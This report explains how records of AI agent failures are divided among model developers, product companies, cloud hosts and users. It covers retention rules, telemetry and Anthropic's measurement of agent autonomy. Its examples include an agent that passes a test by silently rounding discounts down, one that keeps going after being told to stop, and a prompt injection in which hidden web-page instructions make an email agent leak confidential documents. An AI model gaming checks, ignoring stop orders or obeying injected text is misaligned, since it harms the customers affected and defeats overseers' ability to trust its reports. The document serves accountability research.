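# How evidence about AI agent failures is split between model developers, product companies and users

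## The parties behind an AI agent and what each can observe

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as editing files, sending email or buying a plane ticket, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Most current agents are built around a language model, the kind of program that answers questions in a chatbot. A language model only produces text, so an agent also needs ordinary code to turn some of that text into actions.

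A single agent often involves several organisations. The model developer trains the language model and often runs it on its own servers, where customers' programs send it requests through an API (application programming interface). The product company builds the agent, meaning the code around the model, the standing instructions and the user interface. A tool provider operates a service that the agent acts on, such as a cloud host or a payment service. The user is the person or firm that gives the agent its task and bears the consequences.

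One firm can be both the model developer and the product company. Anthropic trains the Claude models and makes the coding agent Claude Code, and OpenAI trains the GPT models and makes the coding agent Codex. Many other agents come from companies that pay to use another firm's model through an API, and the evidence about each run is then divided among the parties. The model developer sees the text that crosses its API. The product company sees the session, meaning all the model requests and actions in one run of the agent. The tool provider sees authenticated requests to its own service, and the user sees the outcome.

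### How the loop works

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of documentation for programmers, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness, which some writers call a scaffold, is the code that does run things, and it works in a loop.

1. The harness builds a prompt, which is all the text the model will work from, and sends it over the API.
2. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request for one action: the name of a tool and the arguments for it, say a shell command and the folder to run it in.
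3. The harness runs the tool call, if its permission rules allow that, and collects the result.
4. The harness sends a new request with the conversation so far and the result at the end. The cycle returns to step 2 and stops when a reply contains no tool call.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle for Codex CLI, the version of OpenAI's agent that runs on a programmer's own machine. Before the user's message, Codex inserts instructions specific to the model, descriptions of the available tools, a note on file and network permissions, any standing instructions from the user's configuration, and the name of the current folder. If the user types one line, that line comes last in the prompt and may be the smallest part of it. An investigator who has only that line is missing most of the information the model received.

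Codex also resends the history with every request. One reason Bolin gives is to support customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and outputs the model's host does not store after answering. The last request of a short session therefore contains nearly every earlier step. In a long session it may not, because Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute once it passes a set length.

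The party whose machine runs an action has first-hand knowledge of it. Anthropic says the vast majority of tool use involves tools that customers define and run in their own code. The model receives only a description of the tool and, after the call, whatever the customer's code returns. If a buggy harness returns "success" for a command that failed, the model developer sees only "success". But Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and a code sandbox on its own servers, so it has direct access to what those tools ran and what came back.

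### One task from four positions

In an invented but ordinary case, a programmer at a small online shop tells a coding agent that the discount test is failing, and asks it to fix the problem and deploy the new version to the live website. The test is a short program that checks whether the shop's code calculates discounts correctly. The agent comes from a product company that rents its model from a separate model developer, and the shop's site runs on a cloud host's servers.

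The table shows what each party could observe, assuming the harness sends its record of the session to the product company. A harness on the user's own machine may keep that record there instead, in which case the user has the information in the second column as well as the fourth.

| Step | Model developer | Product company | Cloud host (tool provider) | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer types the request; the harness builds the prompt | The prompt, when it arrives | The request, the prompt and the settings behind it | Nothing | The request |
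| The model returns a call to run the tests; the harness runs them | The call, then the test output in the next request | The call, the command as it ran, its timing and any error | Nothing | Progress on the screen |
| The model returns an edit to the discount code; the harness writes it to disk | The edit, and those parts of the code that the harness sent | The edit, and whether the file changed | Nothing | The changed file |
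| The tests pass; the model returns a deploy command; the programmer approves it | The command, and the text that came back | The command, the approval and the text that came back | A request from the shop's account, and what the host's systems did with it | The approval screen |
| The model returns a closing message | The message | The message | Nothing | The message |
| Customers use the new version | Nothing | Nothing | Traffic and server errors | Orders, refunds, complaints |

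Each party sees a different part of the deployment. The harness uses the shop's credentials, so the request can look to the host just like one the programmer sent by hand. The host can establish better than anyone whether the new version went live, but it doesn't know what task led to it. The programmer's approval happens inside the harness, so the model developer cannot tell whether a person looked at the command first unless the harness includes the approval in the next prompt.

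The model developer can have access to more of the model's reasoning than the product company does. Many models produce reasoning before they return a tool call. In the exchange Bolin describes, the harness receives this reasoning as a readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. So the company that knows least about what a command did can hold the fullest text bearing on why the model issued it.

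Suppose instead that the edit in this example made the test pass by rounding every discount down to a whole percent, and that a week later a customer complains about a bill that is slightly too high. The cloud host sees a server running normally. The product company sees a session that ended normally, as does the model developer, if it sees the session at all. Only the shop has evidence of the failure, in the customer's complaint.

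### Traces, outcomes and the difference from chat

A trace is the ordered record of a session, including its prompts, outputs, tool calls and results. The outcome is what changed in the world because of the session, whether or not the trace shows it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also mentions WebArena, a set of browser tasks for testing agents. When a task involves placing an order, WebArena checks for the order in the shop's back end, because a confirmation page can appear even if no order was placed.

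Testers can do this because they own the database. Once the agent is on the market, the reservation is stored in an airline's system, which the model developer cannot log in to.

This problem is much smaller in chat, where the transcript contains most of what happened. A reviewer who knows the subject can usually tell from the transcript whether an answer was false or abusive. Bad advice can still lead to harm later, but a person has first read it and decided to act on it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a law review article, illustrates the difference by noting that a chatbot can explain how to run a phishing campaign (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords), while an agent can run one. The agent's closing message doesn't help much either. As Bolin points out, the main product of a coding agent is often the code it writes or changes on the user's machine, and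 the message only marks the end of the turn. The shop's agent would have ended with the same cheerful sentence whether the discounts were right or wrong.

Little of this reaches a model developer, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows. The company studied how customers use Claude in agents, but reported that it had "no reliable way" to group separate API requests into sessions, so it analysed single tool calls in isolation. It could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered were executed, and it believed that many apparent thefts of data were really tests. A person might also review an agent's work later without the company being able to see it.

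This is one company's description of its position in early 2026, and others may do better. Still, a firm that sells safety as part of its product has little reason to exaggerate how little it can see, so the admission deserves some weight. It is consistent with Codex sending the history with each request, because Codex is only one harness. Another may split a task among several agents that work in parallel, each with its own conversation, or cut old steps in a different way, and the model developer has only a partial view of how its customers build their systems.

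How much a model developer can see depends more on who owns the product than on the technology. Anthropic owns Claude Code, so it can link requests there and follow a piece of work from start to finish. In a later study, it analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, run between October 2025 and April 2026. But even these sessions end when the agent stops, so they don't show errors discovered afterwards, such as a wrong discount.

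### Visibility as a problem of its own

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, examine how to collect information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, which they call visibility. Their measures extend earlier work on tracking AI systems after release. An OpenAI paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit and colleagues, 2023), had already proposed ledgers of agents' actions and identifiers for agents. Chan and colleagues argue that tests before release cannot provide this information, because users and companies later connect a model to new tools, train it further, or wrap it in code that makes it better at pursuing goals. Some harms are also noticeable only across many deployments. They give the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires for a company over a long period, whose bias could be hard to detect at any one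 company but clear across many.

Chan and colleagues assess three measures.

- An agent identifier tells the other side of an interaction that an agent is involved, and possibly which one. On a request to a service it could be as simple as a header, a labelled line at the top of the request. It could also point to an "agent card" listing the underlying model, the tools and permissions of this particular agent, and the people and companies behind it.
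- Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or stops what breaks a rule. It requires no stored log.
- Activity logs are records of an agent's inputs and outputs, which the company running the agent and the tool providers keep for later investigation.

In the shop's case, an identifier would have let the cloud host see that the deploy request came from software, and whose software it was. Monitoring would probably have let the bad discount through, because it works best on clear limits, such as a cap on payment size, and no such limit forbids rounding down. Chan and colleagues expect the log of the company running the agent to be better for understanding how a tool affects the agent's behaviour. They expect the tool provider's log to be better for understanding the effects of the tool itself, but neither log would contain the customer's complaint.

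They present these as options that need more research, and they take the risk to privacy seriously. If an agent does a person's errands, a log of what the agent does is close to a log of what the person does. Chan adds, in a plain-language summary with the same title, that information is only useful if somebody has a process for acting on it.

Both texts rely mainly on the "deployer", the company that runs an AI system and serves it to users, because it tends to have access to all of the system's inputs and outputs. The term covers both companies that serve a bare model over an API and companies that serve a finished agent, and anyone tracing a failure has to distinguish the two. Chan and colleagues note in a footnote that the deployers of the most capable models were, at the time, also their developers. Where such a firm also runs the agent product, it has the fullest view of the system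 and can retrain the model. If a separate product company runs the agent, the party with the fullest view is no longer the one able to retrain the model. If users run a downloadable model on their own hardware, there may be no deployer at all. For that case, Chan and colleagues turn to companies that rent out computing power and to tool providers that could refuse agents without an identifier, though they concede that visibility is much harder to get there.

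Kolt draws on economics and agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. Economists have long studied the problems that arise when the person doing a job knows more than the person who assigned it. An employer cannot fully judge a candidate before hiring and may struggle to check the work afterwards, and the user of an AI agent is in much the same position. Kolt makes visibility one of three principles for governing agents, alongside liability and a duty to serve wider interests than the user's. He also discusses the "many hands" problem, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many parties contributed to a harm. He proposes looking at who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to repair it, judged partly by each party's access to information about the agent and ability to alter it.

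The test is sensible, but it seems to assume that the party with the information will often also have the power to act on it, which isn't the case with the shop. The user can restore the old version of the site, the cloud host can refuse requests, and the product company can rewrite its instructions or tighten permissions, but only the model developer can retrain the model. If the bad rounding came from the model's tendency to change code until a test passes, whatever the code is for, that tendency will appear in every product built on the model, and each product company can at best work around it.

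The shop has one wrong bill and can't tell whether a trait of the model or a bug in the harness caused it. The model developer has traffic from thousands of customers, enough in principle to notice a pattern, but in that traffic the shop's session ends with a passing test and doesn't show the wrong bill. The developer may rely on the same traffic when it makes a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

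## Finding out which records exist and who keeps them

The shop in the earlier example has a customer's complaint and a changed file. Other companies hold most of the records that could explain the wrong discount, and some delete them on a fixed schedule whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. The first job after a failure, before arguing about the cause, is therefore to list each record that might exist, who holds it, and the last day it is likely to exist.

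Which records exist depends mainly on the access route, the path a request takes from the harness to the model. Two companies can use the same coding agent and model but leave quite different records if one reaches the model through the model developer's API and the other through a cloud platform.

The table shows whose systems handle each item during a session, under the terms in force in November 2026. It does not show how long they keep it. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, the type mentioned in the last row.

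| Access route | Prompts and outputs | Full reasoning text | Tool results | Exact model version | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own product, such as Claude Code | Developer, and the user's machine if the harness runs there | Developer | Wherever the tool ran; the developer gets what the harness sends back | Developer | User and tool providers |
| Another company's product on the developer's API | Product company and developer | Developer | Wherever the tool ran; the developer gets what the harness sends back | Developer; the product company knows the name it requested | User and tool providers |
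| The same product through Amazon Bedrock | Product company and AWS | AWS | Wherever the tool ran; AWS gets what the harness sends back | AWS | User and tool providers |
| The same product through Google Cloud | Product company and Google, or Anthropic where it manages the service | Google or Anthropic, likewise | Wherever the tool ran; the host gets what the harness sends back | Google or Anthropic | User and tool providers |
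| The same product through Microsoft | Product company, with Anthropic for Claude and Microsoft for OpenAI's models | Anthropic or Microsoft, likewise | Wherever the tool ran; the host gets what the harness sends back | Anthropic or Microsoft | User and tool providers |
| An open-weight model on the user's hardware | User | User | User | User, who has the model file | User and tool providers |

The developer can't access the final state on any route, except for files in a sandbox it hosts. The developer doesn't appear in the Bedrock row, so it is least likely to notice a failure on that route unless someone reports it.

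### How long the developers keep API traffic

Two Anthropic pages differ on how long the company keeps API data. According to *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days of receiving or generating them. *API and data retention*, written for programmers, describes prompts and outputs as not retained by default, except for the company's most capable models. Both can be true if "within 30 days" often means much sooner. An investigator should treat day 30 as the latest possible deletion date and shouldn't count on the records lasting that long.

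OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. The logs may contain prompts, responses and scores from classifiers, which are programs that check text for signs of misuse. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company keeps Gemini API prompts, the context sent with them and the model's output for 55 days.

The companies keep these logs to catch people who break their rules, and a customer with a bug has no obvious right to see them. For example, a customer can tell Bedrock not to store a response, but AWS's *Data retention* warns that for some models AWS may still keep it for safety review, in a form the customer cannot retrieve.

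Some API features also have to store data to work. OpenAI's Responses API, which many agents use, saves response data for at least 30 days by default, and its Conversations feature keeps data until the customer deletes it. Anthropic keeps the results of batch jobs for 29 days. If a product company builds on Claude Managed Agents, where Anthropic runs the harness, Anthropic normally keeps the session transcript until the customer deletes it. A harness that sends the whole history with every request doesn't need any of these features, so they may hold no record of what the agent did. The product company's engineers know which features their agent uses, but the user almost never does.

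Anthropic keeps records much longer once a classifier flags a conversation. It stores the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Google Cloud can store suspicious-looking prompts to ordinary Gemini models for up to 90 days. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

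The records that developers keep longest are mostly about suspected wrongdoing, and records of honest mistakes are usually among the first to be deleted. In a reply to a US government request for comments, Anthropic (2026) describes agents that do harm while staying inside their permissions, with no attacker and no misuse. In one example, a user tells an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user means only the messages that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes everything that fits either. Nothing in that session looks like abuse, so there is no reason for a misuse classifier to flag it, and the ordinary short retention period applies. The wrong discount is a similar case.

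When a user submits a bug report or a thumbs-down, Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years. If the shop's programmer had pressed the feedback button that day, the record would have lasted much longer than the ordinary log, but the tests had passed and the programmer saw no reason to complain.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Developers sometimes hold records even for customers with zero data retention. This happens often enough that an investigator should check, though the customer may assume there are none.

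Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers, along with whatever the law requires. It may also keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. The arrangement covers one organisation at a time, so a second organisation under the same account needs its own approval. It doesn't cover batch jobs, uploaded files, Anthropic's hosted code sandbox or its connector for outside tools, and the API doesn't block customers from using them. A programmer who switches on the sandbox may not realise that the arrangement doesn't cover its contents, which can last up to 30 days.

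OpenAI's exceptions to zero retention are similar. Features that need to store data still do so, and OpenAI keeps an image for manual review if its scanner detects possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, with written notice, when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. If an agent sends data to a tool run by another company, that company's retention policy applies rather than the model developer's, so the tool provider may have a copy of something the model developer never stored.

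Anthropic narrowed the arrangement further in June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30-day retention for its most capable models on every platform, because some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. One example it gives is an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will get through. Customers objected, and Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Claude Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the terms, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

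Both companies have since looked for ways to monitor misuse without holding the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun testing a system that sends it a narrow safety signal while zero retention stays in force. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September, describes a scheme in which the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of that data, and any warnings go to the customer's staff. Until the scheme is ready, Anthropic is offering eligible customers temporary zero retention on the Fable models, according to its *Covered Models*. On Bedrock, the offer ends on December 31, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

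The new scheme only partly helps someone tracing a failure. A customer that would have had no stored traffic under plain zero retention may now have some, in storage it controls. But Anthropic's staff don't have to see any of it, and the scans look for things like cyberattacks and stolen credentials. A model that cuts corners on discount code would not trigger them, so Anthropic learns about the problem only if the customer reports it.

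### What cloud platforms pass to the model's developer

Bedrock has the firmest general rule on what model developers can see. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that only AWS can enter, so the developer cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and completions.

Part of 2026 appears to have been an exception. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, AWS required customers to choose a setting that instructed it to retain their data and share it with the model's provider. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) described, at the time, 30 days of retention at Anthropic with human review. By November AWS was calling the setting "legacy". AWS now keeps Fable traffic on its own systems for up to 30 days and has its own staff do the required human review. It says it doesn't share content with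 model providers "today", which leaves open whether it ever did. Anyone tracing a session from June needs the terms that applied then, which aren't on the current page.

Google's position is less clear. It logs all prompts and responses for the Claude Fable and Mythos models for up to 30 days. Anthropic says this data stays in Google's environment, but Google says that customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must enable sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Google also says that it and the model providers run automated tools over the logged data. Perhaps the text stays on Google's disks and Anthropic's software examines it there, which would fit both statements. The wording is ambiguous, so a product company that needs to know should ask for an answer in writing. Google Cloud also offers Claude in two forms, one that Google manages and one that Anthropic manages. In the second, Anthropic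 handles the data under its own retention policy.

On Microsoft's Foundry platform, which company handles a customer's data depends on whose model it is. Microsoft says that Anthropic operates the Claude models there and is the data processor, meaning it handles the data on the customer's behalf. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes a service that Anthropic operates even where the computers belong to Microsoft. InfoQ (2026) notes that automatic safeguards can flag content for Anthropic's own reviewers, so a customer's text can leave Azure. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* stated in 2024 that prompts and completions were not available to OpenAI. A user who knows only that the product "runs on Azure" can't tell which developer, if any, might have seen the session.

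The product company may have its own copy on these platforms if logging was on. Google Cloud can write requests and responses to a database table that the customer owns, but this is off by default, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. For the Gemini API, Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes logs that belong to the customer and are on by default for the main type of request in projects created since October 26, 2026. A small product company that never changed the Gemini API setting could therefore have logs or lack them depending on when it created its project.

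### Privacy settings in the product

When a separate company makes the agent, its terms apply in addition to the host's. Coding products such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot may have a privacy setting for users to check, and their terms may differ between personal and business plans. A product company can make three promises that are easy to confuse: not to train models on a customer's code, not to store the session, and to arrange for the model developer not to store it. A company that promises only the first may still store the session.

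A product company can also pass on better retention terms than its users could get alone. Anthropic allows some products built on Claude to offer zero retention on the Fable models to their own business customers. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, says in Anthropic's September announcement that under the new scheme "customer data and identities never leave our side". In that case the product company could be the only party with the whole session, and the investigator has to find out which setting was on at the time. A user who turned on privacy mode last week may still have a stored session from the month before.

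### Reasoning the product company cannot read

Codex's harness receives a readable summary and an encrypted block instead of the model's full reasoning. Anthropic and Google also return summaries for many of their models. A summary might omit the one sentence that records the decision to round the discounts down.

Under zero data retention, OpenAI doesn't store the encrypted block of reasoning, and the customer's harness can save the block but can't decrypt it. In principle, the reasoning could still be recovered if the harness kept the block and OpenAI agreed to decrypt it. This isn't possible if the harness saves only readable text.

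In long sessions, Anthropic's API can also save space by clearing earlier reasoning and old tool results from the conversation while the agent works. As with Codex's shortened histories, the last request may then lack much of what the model read earlier.

Developers have a commercial reason to hide a model's full reasoning, since a rival could train its own model on it. When OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one of its reasons. An open-weight model's reasoning isn't hidden, so a user who saves everything the model produces has the full text.

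### Session files and telemetry

The best record of a failure is sometimes on the computer of the person who complained about it. A harness that runs on a programmer's computer can save the session to disk as it goes, including the tool results as they came back. But the user can edit these files or lose them when switching laptops, and the harness may delete old ones automatically. Anyone investigating should copy the session folder before trying to reproduce the failure.

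A second copy may exist if the agent was used through a company account. Anthropic's Compliance API lets organisations collect records of their staff's use of Claude, which can include transcripts of Claude Code sessions on users' own machines. How long Anthropic stores those transcripts depends on the employer's arrangement. The default is six years, compared with 30 days or less for ordinary API traffic. Customers with its health-data arrangement get 30 days, and Anthropic doesn't collect local sessions under zero data retention.

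Product companies usually rely on telemetry, the measurements that software sends out about its own operation. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry, records each step as a "span" with a start, an end and some labels, and links the spans of one piece of work into a trace. Its conventions for generative AI include shared names for model requests, tool calls and similar operations, which helps when two companies compare records.

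Microsoft recommends logging prompts, responses, the sources of retrieved text, the tools invoked, their arguments and the permissions in effect, and using one stable identifier across all turns of a conversation. In its example, an email agent asks a research agent to look something up. The research agent fetches a web page containing hidden instructions and passes them on as trusted text, and the email agent then forwards confidential documents to an outsider. Conventional monitoring shows no errors or alerts because every part of the software worked as designed. Only a record of where each piece of the prompt came from would show when text from the web page was first treated as an instruction.

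A telemetry trace may contain timings and token counts (the amount of text processed) without any of the prompt's text. Customers with Anthropic's health-data arrangement, for instance, can export metadata from its OpenTelemetry service. Once Anthropic has delivered the data, the customer's chosen monitoring service holds it under its own retention rules. The product company's engineers may have forgotten that they set up the export, so it's worth asking them who receives their traces as well as whether they keep any.

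### Products that switch between models

Some products, such as Amazon's coding agent Kiro, send requests to several developers' models, and the user may not know which one answered. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and MiniMax, along with the GLM and Qwen families, all hosted on Bedrock. Given Bedrock's general rule, none of those developers can look up a Kiro session that went wrong. A user who doesn't know which model answered also can't tell which developer to complain to.

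The product's routing record shows where each request went, and a request ID ties it to the other logs. Somarouthu describes an alarm that looked like a fault across an entire new model. An AI agent that investigates such alarms for the Kiro team used request IDs to match every error to its routing record, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the separate groups of servers that handle requests. The other groups had none. Without the routing record, the model would have been blamed for a fault in the system that served it. These failures were interrupted responses, which show up as errors. A wrong discount produces no error to match, so somebody would have to find the bad session by hand before the request ID became useful.

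A model developer can switch models too. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic can block some cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 and send them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic put this at under 5% of sessions. A log that records only the requested model will be wrong for those sessions. Undated names cause a similar but milder problem, because they can later point to a different version. OpenAI's list of models includes both dated snapshots, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, and plain names, such as gpt-6.1-sol. The harness should save the model name from both the request and the response.

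### Reasons for keeping less

If everyone stored everything, the people whose data it is would have good reason to object. A coding agent's prompts contain a company's source code. An office agent's prompts may contain privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, which only certain staff are allowed to read. Anthropic's customers told it that each additional firm holding their data meant notifying their own customers and changing contracts. A consultant quoted by InfoQ said that a large Dutch bank doesn't allow Claude through Foundry because there was no European option for processing the data. The product company also has secrets to protect, since its instructions to the model and its routing rules may be much of what it sells.

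Protecting privacy doesn't require deleting every record. Anthropic's reply to the US government lists audit logs that support incident investigation among the established practices for companies that deploy agents, and adds that the right amount depends on what the agent can reach. A coding assistant in a sandbox needs less than an agent that can change a live website. That seems right, and companies can also delete the content of a session sooner than the facts about it. Google Cloud, for example, still records token counts and response times for customers with zero retention on OpenAI's models. A product company could keep the request ID, the model version, the time and the name of each tool for a year with little effect on anyone's privacy. Those records wouldn't explain a wrong discount, but they would show which developer to ask and which deployment to examine.

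### A failure noticed 45 days late

Suppose the shop's agent ran on October 1, 2026, and the bookkeeper noticed the wrong discounts on November 15. The product company uses a Claude model through Anthropic's API on standard terms, and the model isn't one with compulsory retention. The table gives the latest date for each record, and a few rows show what would have happened under other arrangements. Most of the retention periods are maximums, so a record may be deleted earlier.

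| Date | Day | What disappears | When this applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2026 | 0 | The host's copy of prompts and outputs, as soon as it has answered | Zero data retention |
| October 30, 2026 | 29 | Stored results of a batch job | The harness used Anthropic's batch feature |
| October 31, 2026 | 30 | Anthropic's copy of the API inputs and outputs | The shop's actual case |
| October 31, 2026 | 30 | Files left in Anthropic's hosted sandbox | The agent ran code there |
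| November 15, 2026 | 45 | Nothing; the bookkeeper notices the failure | |
| November 25, 2026 | 55 | Google's copy of prompts, context and outputs | The agent used the Gemini API instead |
| December 30, 2026 | 90 | Prompts that Google's classifiers flagged | An ordinary Gemini model on Google Cloud, under standard online terms |
| October 1, 2028 | 2 years | Inputs and outputs that Anthropic's classifiers flagged | The session looked like misuse |
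| October 1, 2032 | 6 years | The transcript of the local session | Claude Code, in an organisation whose records Anthropic collects by default |

In the shop's case, the model developer's copy is deleted first, at least 15 days before anyone has a reason to look for it. The remaining evidence has to come from the product company's trace, the session files on the programmer's computer, the shop's own history of code changes and the cloud host's record of the deployment. No common rule sets how long any of these are kept. The product company can still show Anthropic what its model did if the harness saved the prompts and the model's replies, but nobody can if it saved only timings. In either case, the changed line of code can still be read.

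With zero retention, the host's copy would have been gone on the first day, so noticing the failure sooner would not have helped. With Gemini, the bookkeeper would have had ten days left to ask Google to preserve the log, with no assurance that Google would agree to open it.

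## Measuring agent behavior from the model developer's side

A model developer that can't see how one job turned out can still count what its model does across thousands of customers, as Anthropic did in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy. Anthropic disclosed the study's limits, so readers can work out what they could and couldn't learn from each figure about a failure like the shop's.

### Tool calls from many products, sessions from one

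Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, made by agents that thousands of different customers had built. This sample covers many kinds of agent but doesn't show any task from start to finish. Anthropic also studied complete sessions from its own product, Claude Code, which show whole tasks but are almost all software engineering.

Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data, so Anthropic used Claude to analyze it. Claude estimated how complex each task was, whether a person was involved and what safeguards seemed to be in place, and could answer "not inferable" when it couldn't tell from the text. It also scored each API call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. The risk scale ran from 1, where a mistake would have no consequences, to 10, where it could do substantial harm. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and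 averaged their scores. It checked Claude's labels against internal data where it could, and it regards the scores as a way to compare actions, not as precise measurements.

Claude was classifying its own work, so it may have missed its own mistakes. If it accepts rounding down as a fix when it writes the discount code, it may accept it again when it classifies the transcript. This is less of a problem for the API sample, because Anthropic mostly asked Claude what kind of action each call was, rather than whether the action was right.

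Anthropic did have Claude judge success in its own employees' Claude Code sessions. By Claude's judgment, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The worry applies fully here. The shop's session ended with passing tests and a cheerful message, and a classifier with no other evidence would probably have called it a success.

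Anthropic can use whole sessions to study how people react to the agent. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for newer users. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct Claude or supply technical context it lacked. These interruptions are the closest thing in the study to a record of failures as users saw them, but they include only mistakes that users noticed while the agent was still working.

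### What the percentages count

In the API sample, Anthropic found that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to take irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic describes its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. When its staff checked Claude's labels by hand, the "no person involved" labels were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes reported a person where there was none. This can happen when a prompt contains a person's words but nobody is steering the agent, as when an agent moderates messages on a forum. Because the errors run mostly in one direction, the true share should be lower than the measured one. Anthropic attaches this warning to the 80% figure and to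 a comparison in which apparent human involvement falls from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, but the same reasoning applies to the 73%. If one in ten of the "person involved" labels were wrong, for example, the 73% would fall to about 66%.

But the 73% figure can also undercount human oversight, because Anthropic can't see reviews that happen outside the API, such as an employee checking every purchase order an agent drafts. The figure is therefore a ceiling only on the involvement Claude could find in the prompts, and total human oversight could be higher or lower.

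The 0.8% is a share of calls, about 8,000 in the sample, and the share of sessions with an irreversible action could be much higher. A coding agent can make dozens of calls to read and edit files before it makes one that matters. If the average session had 50 calls and no session contained more than one irreversible action, 0.8% of calls would mean that 40% of sessions had one. The 50 is made up and the real share may be very different, but Anthropic can't calculate it without knowing which calls belong to the same session. Anthropic notes that sampling by call also gives extra weight to agents that make many calls. This probably helps explain why software engineering made up nearly half of the sample.

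Reversible mistakes can also be expensive. Claude might well have classed the shop's deployment as reversible because the shop can restore its old code in a minute, but the shop would still have to find and refund every customer it overcharged.

### Simulated trades and staged thefts

A real purchase and a simulated one can look identical from the API. A company building a trading agent may first connect it to a simulator that returns "order filled" without spending anything, and later replace the simulator with a real exchange under the same tool name. One of Anthropic's clusters consisted of agents trading cryptocurrency on their own, with an average autonomy score of 7.7 and a risk score of 2.2. Some or all of those trades may have been simulated.

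It is even harder to tell whether an apparent data theft is real, because people who test security try to make their tests look real. Among the examples Anthropic published, the cluster with the highest average risk score, 6.0, contained calls that built hidden ways to steal API keys, the passwords that programs use. Anthropic expects many of its riskiest clusters to be tests. It could ask the customers, who know when they are running a test, but that isn't practical for a sample of a million calls from thousands of customers.

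### Joining requests into sessions

Some of these problems would be smaller if Anthropic could reassemble API requests into sessions. This is difficult because a request contains no reliable identifier for the agent run it belongs to, and one product company's account can send requests from thousands of users' sessions at once.

Anthropic says that it analysed actions in isolation, but a footnote explains that Claude read each call together with its instructions and conversation history. Both statements are accurate, because a request includes the steps that came before it and none that came after. How much Claude saw therefore depended on which call was sampled, and that was a matter of chance. If the sample had included the call in which the shop's agent edited the discount code, Claude would have seen the programmer's request, the failing test and the edit. It would not have seen the tests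 pass or the site go live, since those appear only in later requests. If the sample had included the deploy command instead, Claude would also have seen the tests pass, but not the host's response or what happened to customers.

A developer could try to match requests by their text. In a simple loop, each request begins with the text of the previous one, so software could link them while the developer still has them. This should work for many plain agents. It fails when a harness replaces old history with a summary or rewrites the top of the prompt at each step. Products that switch between models are harder still, because some steps go to another developer.

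Subagents cause a similar problem. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes them as other copies of Claude that work in parallel on parts of a task, and says the work is then no longer neatly visible as one thread, even to the user. A subagent may start from a new prompt that contains only its part of the task. Its requests then share little text with those of the agent that created it.

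The harness can identify which requests belong together because it sent them. In its reply to the US government, Anthropic called the harness "the natural home for observability and verification". If every harness put a session number on its requests, the model developer could join them without guessing. But the product company would have to add the number and accept that the developer could then follow its users' work from step to step. Customers who chose zero data retention may not want that. Anthropic recommends that companies work together to develop methods of linking requests that preserve privacy.

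Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, which is another reason to look beyond single ones. OpenAI adds that risks can develop during a task, for example if an agent continues after someone tells it to stop. One request with its full history might be enough to catch that agent, but not to catch people who coordinate across several accounts, because each account has its own history.

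### Rare behaviour inside large groups

Anthropic's system drops any cluster with too few distinct tool calls or too few customers, because a cluster containing one customer could reveal what that customer is doing. But the rule also removes any task that only a handful of customers use Claude for. If one product company's agents misbehave in an unusual way ten thousand times, that behavior can still be missing from the results.

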